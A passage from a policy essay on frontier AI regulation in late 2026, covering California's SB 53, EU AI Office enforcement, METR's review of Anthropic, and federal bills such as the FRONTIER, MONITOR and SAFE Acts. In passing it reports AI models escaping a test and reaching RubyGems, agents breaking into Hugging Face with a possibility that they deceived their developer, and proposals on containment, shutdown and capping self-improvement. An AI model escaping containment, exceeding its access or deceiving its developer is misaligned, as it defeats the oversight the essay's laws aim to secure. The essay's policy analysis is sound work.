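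The ambiguity may protect OpenAI less than it appears to. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but makes no such exception for failing to comply with the framework. A court could decide what the framework meant and find a violation even if OpenAI had sincerely read it differently. In contract cases, judges often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. They may be more lenient when the state seeks a penalty.

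The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced a case or penalty over the release by early December. If it sued and won, the fine might be a few million dollars. A ruling on how to interpret a framework would matter more, because every large developer would then have to write its promises knowing that a court might interpret them.

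### Promises that a company can rewrite

OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model and called it a clarification. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification only for a material change. A developer that can decide what its promise means when it releases a model has less need to rewrite the promise.

Developers also rewrite their own safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards weren't ready with a promise to delay only in narrower circumstances, partly because a pause by one careful company might just let others take the lead. That argument about competition is reasonable, and it is also a good reason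 not to rely on promises that each company makes alone.

SB 53 allows such changes because it binds a company only to the current text of its framework. The law requires the framework to cover how the developer will revisit and update it, so a company could bind itself further by promising, for example, never to weaken a safeguard without a month's notice and a vote of its board. Breaking that promise would then be a violation, but no company has to make one.

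The EU has a better way to hold companies to their safety commitments. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding under Article 93(3) of the AI Act. The provider can't then change the commitment by posting a new document on its website. If it breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen a case it had closed.

Someone also has to check whether a company's account of its own risks is accurate. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August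 risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement, but outsiders had found a gap in a safety document that the public could not have found by reading the document.

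Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers can't judge it. No law required Anthropic to give METR access. The understatement in August probably wouldn't have violated SB 53 if Anthropic made it reasonably and in good faith.

### Enforcement in Brussels and Beijing

The Commission has been more active than California but has not imposed a fine. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. An incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests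 covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Commission maintains that OpenAI owed it a report, it must think the Act covers at least some incidents during testing. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May, but a report still missing in August would arguably be a continuing breach.

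In September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests for information a necessary first step but said they could not enforce the Act on their own. He is right, but four months is a short time to complete a case. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days just to answer its preliminary findings, and it would lose credibility if a court threw out its first fine.

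China's regulator acts against AI products far more often, but it doesn't appear to have punished a frontier developer in any publicly known case for neglecting the risks of weapons, hacking or loss of control. This is unsurprising because China's binding rules barely cover those risks.

### Too few inspectors

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That expertise is useful for investigating break-ins, but the office may need more help from outside biologists when a model might help with a pathogen.

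In May, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Brando Benifei, who signed the letter and led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Full access to a model's weights is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know how to get the model to show what it can do, and each large developer has many more people who know how.

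The American states' laws leave less to inspect, so the states need fewer inspectors. But they still need people who can tell a serious incident report from a trivial one, or notice that a summary of internal risks leaves out an obvious test. California gave that work to an emergency-management office. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its regulator, which should make it easier to hire specialists without competing with flood and wildfire response for funding.

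### What employees can do instead

A regulator with few inspectors depends heavily on insiders to report problems. California's whistleblower protection, in section 1107 of its Labor Code, covers only safety staff. It doesn't mention contractors or outside advisers, although developers often use both to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

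The remedies are modest too. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that a whistleblower who sues under the act can get only an injunction and legal fees. A court could order the company to rehire a dismissed safety researcher, but the act itself offers no compensation for lost pay or forfeited shares. Even if other state laws allow damages, someone with valuable shares in the company would be taking a large financial risk by speaking up.

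Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections may do little for an engineer whose employer, contract and workplace are all in San Francisco. The AI Office's confidential reporting tool could still help in such cases, because a small team of inspectors can learn from an anonymous tip which documents to demand.

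## Choosing a remedy: more state laws, a federal law or both

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the state's frontier law doesn't let any official stop a dangerous model. In December 2026, American lawmakers had several options. State legislatures could strengthen their own laws. Congress could pass a federal frontier law that either preempted (displaced) state laws or left them in place. Congress could also preempt state laws without replacing them, as the House of Representatives tried to do in 2025.

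### Preemption without a replacement

The House added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. LawAI, a legal research institute that supports some preemption, writes that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". It would have placed no requirements on developers.

President Trump then tried to discourage the states with an executive order in December 2025. It threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Sen. Chris Murphy's office. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month, and because a president can't repeal a state statute, California's SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

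In March 2026 the White House again called for preemption in its National AI Policy Framework. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped remove the moratorium, released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported. Murphy and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, introduced a bill to repeal the December order. Neither proposal has become law.

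Meanwhile the administration's executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model up to 30 days before release. It expressly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the order also requires a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The order gives no role to CAISI, which already tests models for safety. A hacking test wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon.

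In late September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the AI industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then formed a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

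That deadline is a year before the first audits under the Illinois law, and speed is the best argument for this approach. But a company that missed the deadline would apparently break no statute, and the next president could quickly drop the arrangement. Companies may comply anyway, because Commerce's export-control letter to Anthropic in June showed what the government can do to a developer without a new law. An unwritten threat of that kind could make a company careful, but the company still wouldn't know which safeguards would be enough.

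### California's proposals

Newsom's executive order of September 2026 revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The order convened four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They advised a state agency on a report published on 18 November.

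The report described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

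These recommendations would close several of SB 53's gaps. Under a state standard, a developer could no longer comply just by following a weak framework. Testing during training would cover a model the company never meant to release, like the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. The maker of the weapons chatbot would have to satisfy an outside tester, and if it released the chatbot anyway, the state could switch the chatbot off, at least on servers the company controls.

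It is less clear whom the new rules would bind. The governor's office says "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards, which, taken literally, includes a two-person firm that sells a spell checker. The legislature would presumably choose a narrower group, and that choice would determine whether the law covered a cheap model that is unusually good at biology.

The cap on self-improvement would be the hardest part to write. A company could keep one engineer to approve whatever the model proposed and say that a human was involved. A useful rule would have to be based on something measurable, such as the computing power used for experiments that no person has reviewed. Because California would be acting alone, a developer could also move that research to another state.

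The legislature would have to pass this for it to become law. A bill from the 2027 regular session would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it an urgent measure.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Its main duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

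The draft went further than the state laws on audits. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one. The verifiers would check twice a year whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether it had complied with the law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also protect whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

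But it gave no federal agency the power to veto a release, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. An online essay, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, called it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. If an audit went badly, officials would know, but the developer could still release the model.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn a floor for AI legislation into a ceiling. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). LawAI concluded that Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower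 preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's frontier provisions and narrowing the preemption, according to a release on Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional statements. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its tiers:

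| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish facts about each model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
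| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and it covers some companies that state laws do not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and had $60 million in revenue would be a large developer under this bill but not under California's law. A laboratory that had spent as much but had no revenue would still avoid the main duties, because it would not meet the revenue test.

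The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a better definition of a reportable incident. It counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, if its prototype was above the compute threshold, whether or not the agents had deceived the company. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also wider and includes help with a cyber weapon, so it can cover a gang that directs an attack itself.

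Other parts of the bill are weaker. Officials could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so they could never add a small model that turned out to be dangerous. The verifier would also judge a very large developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with $500 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. Most people would want a better reason to accept that risk, particularly since many of those at risk would receive little of the benefit.

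ARI's blueprint (2026) offers a useful test for any federal bill. It calls for independent checks, federal visibility into both internal models and the automation of AI research, and minimum standards that define adequate safety. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on independent checks and requires reports on risks from internal use, but it leaves the minimum standards to a new official in the Commerce Department, who could set demanding ones or only require more paperwork.

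In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill, and Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong audit provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He also hoped that a committee would take up the bill in September.

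Congress has moved slowly. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Even bills that clear committee can wait a long time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### How hard it should be to stop a model

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the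 order.

Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the export-control letter in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Executives would probably worry more about the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations.

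Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so the power as described there wouldn't cover a nerve agent.

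Officials would also have to convince a court first, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. A company that lost two products for 18 days because of evidence it never saw in writing understandably wants officials to prove their case. But court review takes time, and it is difficult to show that the danger from a weapons chatbot is "imminent". Thousands of people might be able to misuse it, yet nobody could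 say who would or when. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this difficulty by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the danger must already exist, even if no attack has begun.

A reasonable compromise would let officials act first and make them defend the decision in court within days. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's preemption clause, which it called "not precise enough". By early December nobody appeared to have introduced the draft in Congress.

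OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published earlier in the year, would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would often miss that deadline, allowing developers to release models before it had finished evaluating them.

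### The bills of December 2026

Congress had three stronger proposals by 4 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined the bill in November. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

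| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a model | Effect on state frontier laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Independent testers, at every stage | The state, in an emergency | Would strengthen California's | Report only |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | No agency | Preempted for three years | Discussion draft, which the FRONTIER Act partly replaced |
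| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | Preempted | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | The government, through a court | Some preempted | Under revision |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | The federal government | Stronger laws survive | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
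| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The federal government, by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would regulate AI more like medicine, requiring approval before any advanced model could go on sale. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The idea is also familiar to the industry, since OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS.

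SAFE would do the most to regulate models inside a company. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, and the model would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which would help a victim like Hugging Face.

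The drawback is that most of SAFE would start only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of its duties would apply from January 2029. The government would also have to find evaluators good enough to work inside the leading laboratories, which pay far more than it does.

### Who pays for the patchwork

Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws is expensive. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans complains that New York's RAISE Act slows innovation and makes one state a de facto national regulator. The office lists mandatory annual audits among the burdens, but the amended act that takes effect in January doesn't require any.

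Good figures on the cost of compliance are scarce, but only a handful of companies train models with more than 10^26 operations and so have to comply. The three state frontier laws share most of their text, and a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest version of each duty, such as reporting every incident within 72 hours. If the three laws together cost a large developer $10 million a year, that would equal what Anthropic earns in about 80 minutes.

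Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and sparing start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The state laws that the bill would preempt also spare most start-ups.

Use-specific laws affect many more businesses, and most of the 150 state AI laws of 2025 were of this kind. A company with 15 employees that sells an AI receptionist to clinics may have to read the health, privacy, chatbot and disclosure laws of every state where it has a customer. If a legal review costs $10,000 a state, 30 states would cost it $300,000, and a company a thousand times its size would pay about the same. The common complaint that state rules overwhelm small companies is therefore plausible, but it applies mainly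 to use-specific laws.

The three frontier laws are easy to comply with together because they mostly require documents. The case for a single national rule gets stronger as states move from requiring disclosure to controlling the models themselves. If California and New York set different safety standards, a developer might have to run two sets of tests on every model. A shutdown order from one state could also take a model away from customers in all the others.

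### One national rule or fifty laboratories

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Frontier law has developed roughly this way. California wrote a template, New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added the audits that the other two had dropped. Congress has since borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and it would have had much less state law to draw on if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

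The comparison is limited because the harm from a failure to contain a dangerous model wouldn't stay within one state, as it would with a failed experiment in school timetables. States also can't judge their laws by counting catastrophes, which will hopefully be too rare for that. But without waiting for a disaster, they can learn which reports are useful and which audits find problems.

The federal government has advantages that no state can match. Its intelligence agencies know which foreign governments are trying to steal model weights, and it can run classified tests and negotiate with China. In the letter, Evans also argues that New York's reach beyond its borders raises problems under the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that limits state interference with interstate trade. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork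 from other states and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has effects outside the state.

These advantages support a federal law, but they don't show that Congress should bar stricter state laws. Federal law often sets a minimum and lets states add to it, as it does with the minimum wage. For cars, the Clean Air Act lets California seek permission for stricter emission standards and lets other states copy them, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do something similar for frontier models if conflicting state standards became a serious problem.

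### Where preemption could draw the line

Congress could separate frontier laws from use-specific ones in more than one way. The Great American AI Act distinguished between developing a model and using it. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office acknowledged that this would preempt the frontier laws, California's training-data law and part of its watermark law. State laws on clinics and deepfakes would mostly have remained in force.

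The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers existing duties. Rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors and generally applicable laws would remain. The training-data law would most likely remain too, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

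This line is clearer, but it does little to reduce the cost of the patchwork, because it removes the laws that bind a few rich developers while keeping those that bind thousands of small businesses. If the aim were to save money, Congress would do better to standardise things like watermark formats and chatbot notices, where the public would lose little from national uniformity. It has good reasons to leave medicine and insurance to the states, which have long regulated both.

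If Congress preempts the frontier laws, it should at least wait until the federal duties are in force. Under the July bill, developers would have had a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Without a matching delay in preemption, they could spend that year with neither state nor federal rules on those subjects. Congress could also adopt the Illinois act's condition that any federal substitute require independent audits.

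### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Axios had predicted in June that if they retook the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main basis for federal AI law. This seems to be happening, since none of the December bills preempts stronger state laws.

Bills that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors who reintroduce them will have friendlier committee chairs, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. A law will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans will probably ask for preemption of state laws in return. Democrats might accept preemption for the three subjects in the July bill if they got binding standards and a power to stop dangerous models. Accepting it in return for a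 federal requirement to publish frameworks would be a bad deal, because the states already require that.

The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January whatever Congress does. In California, Newsom leaves office a few days later, so his successor will decide whether to sign a law based on the November report.
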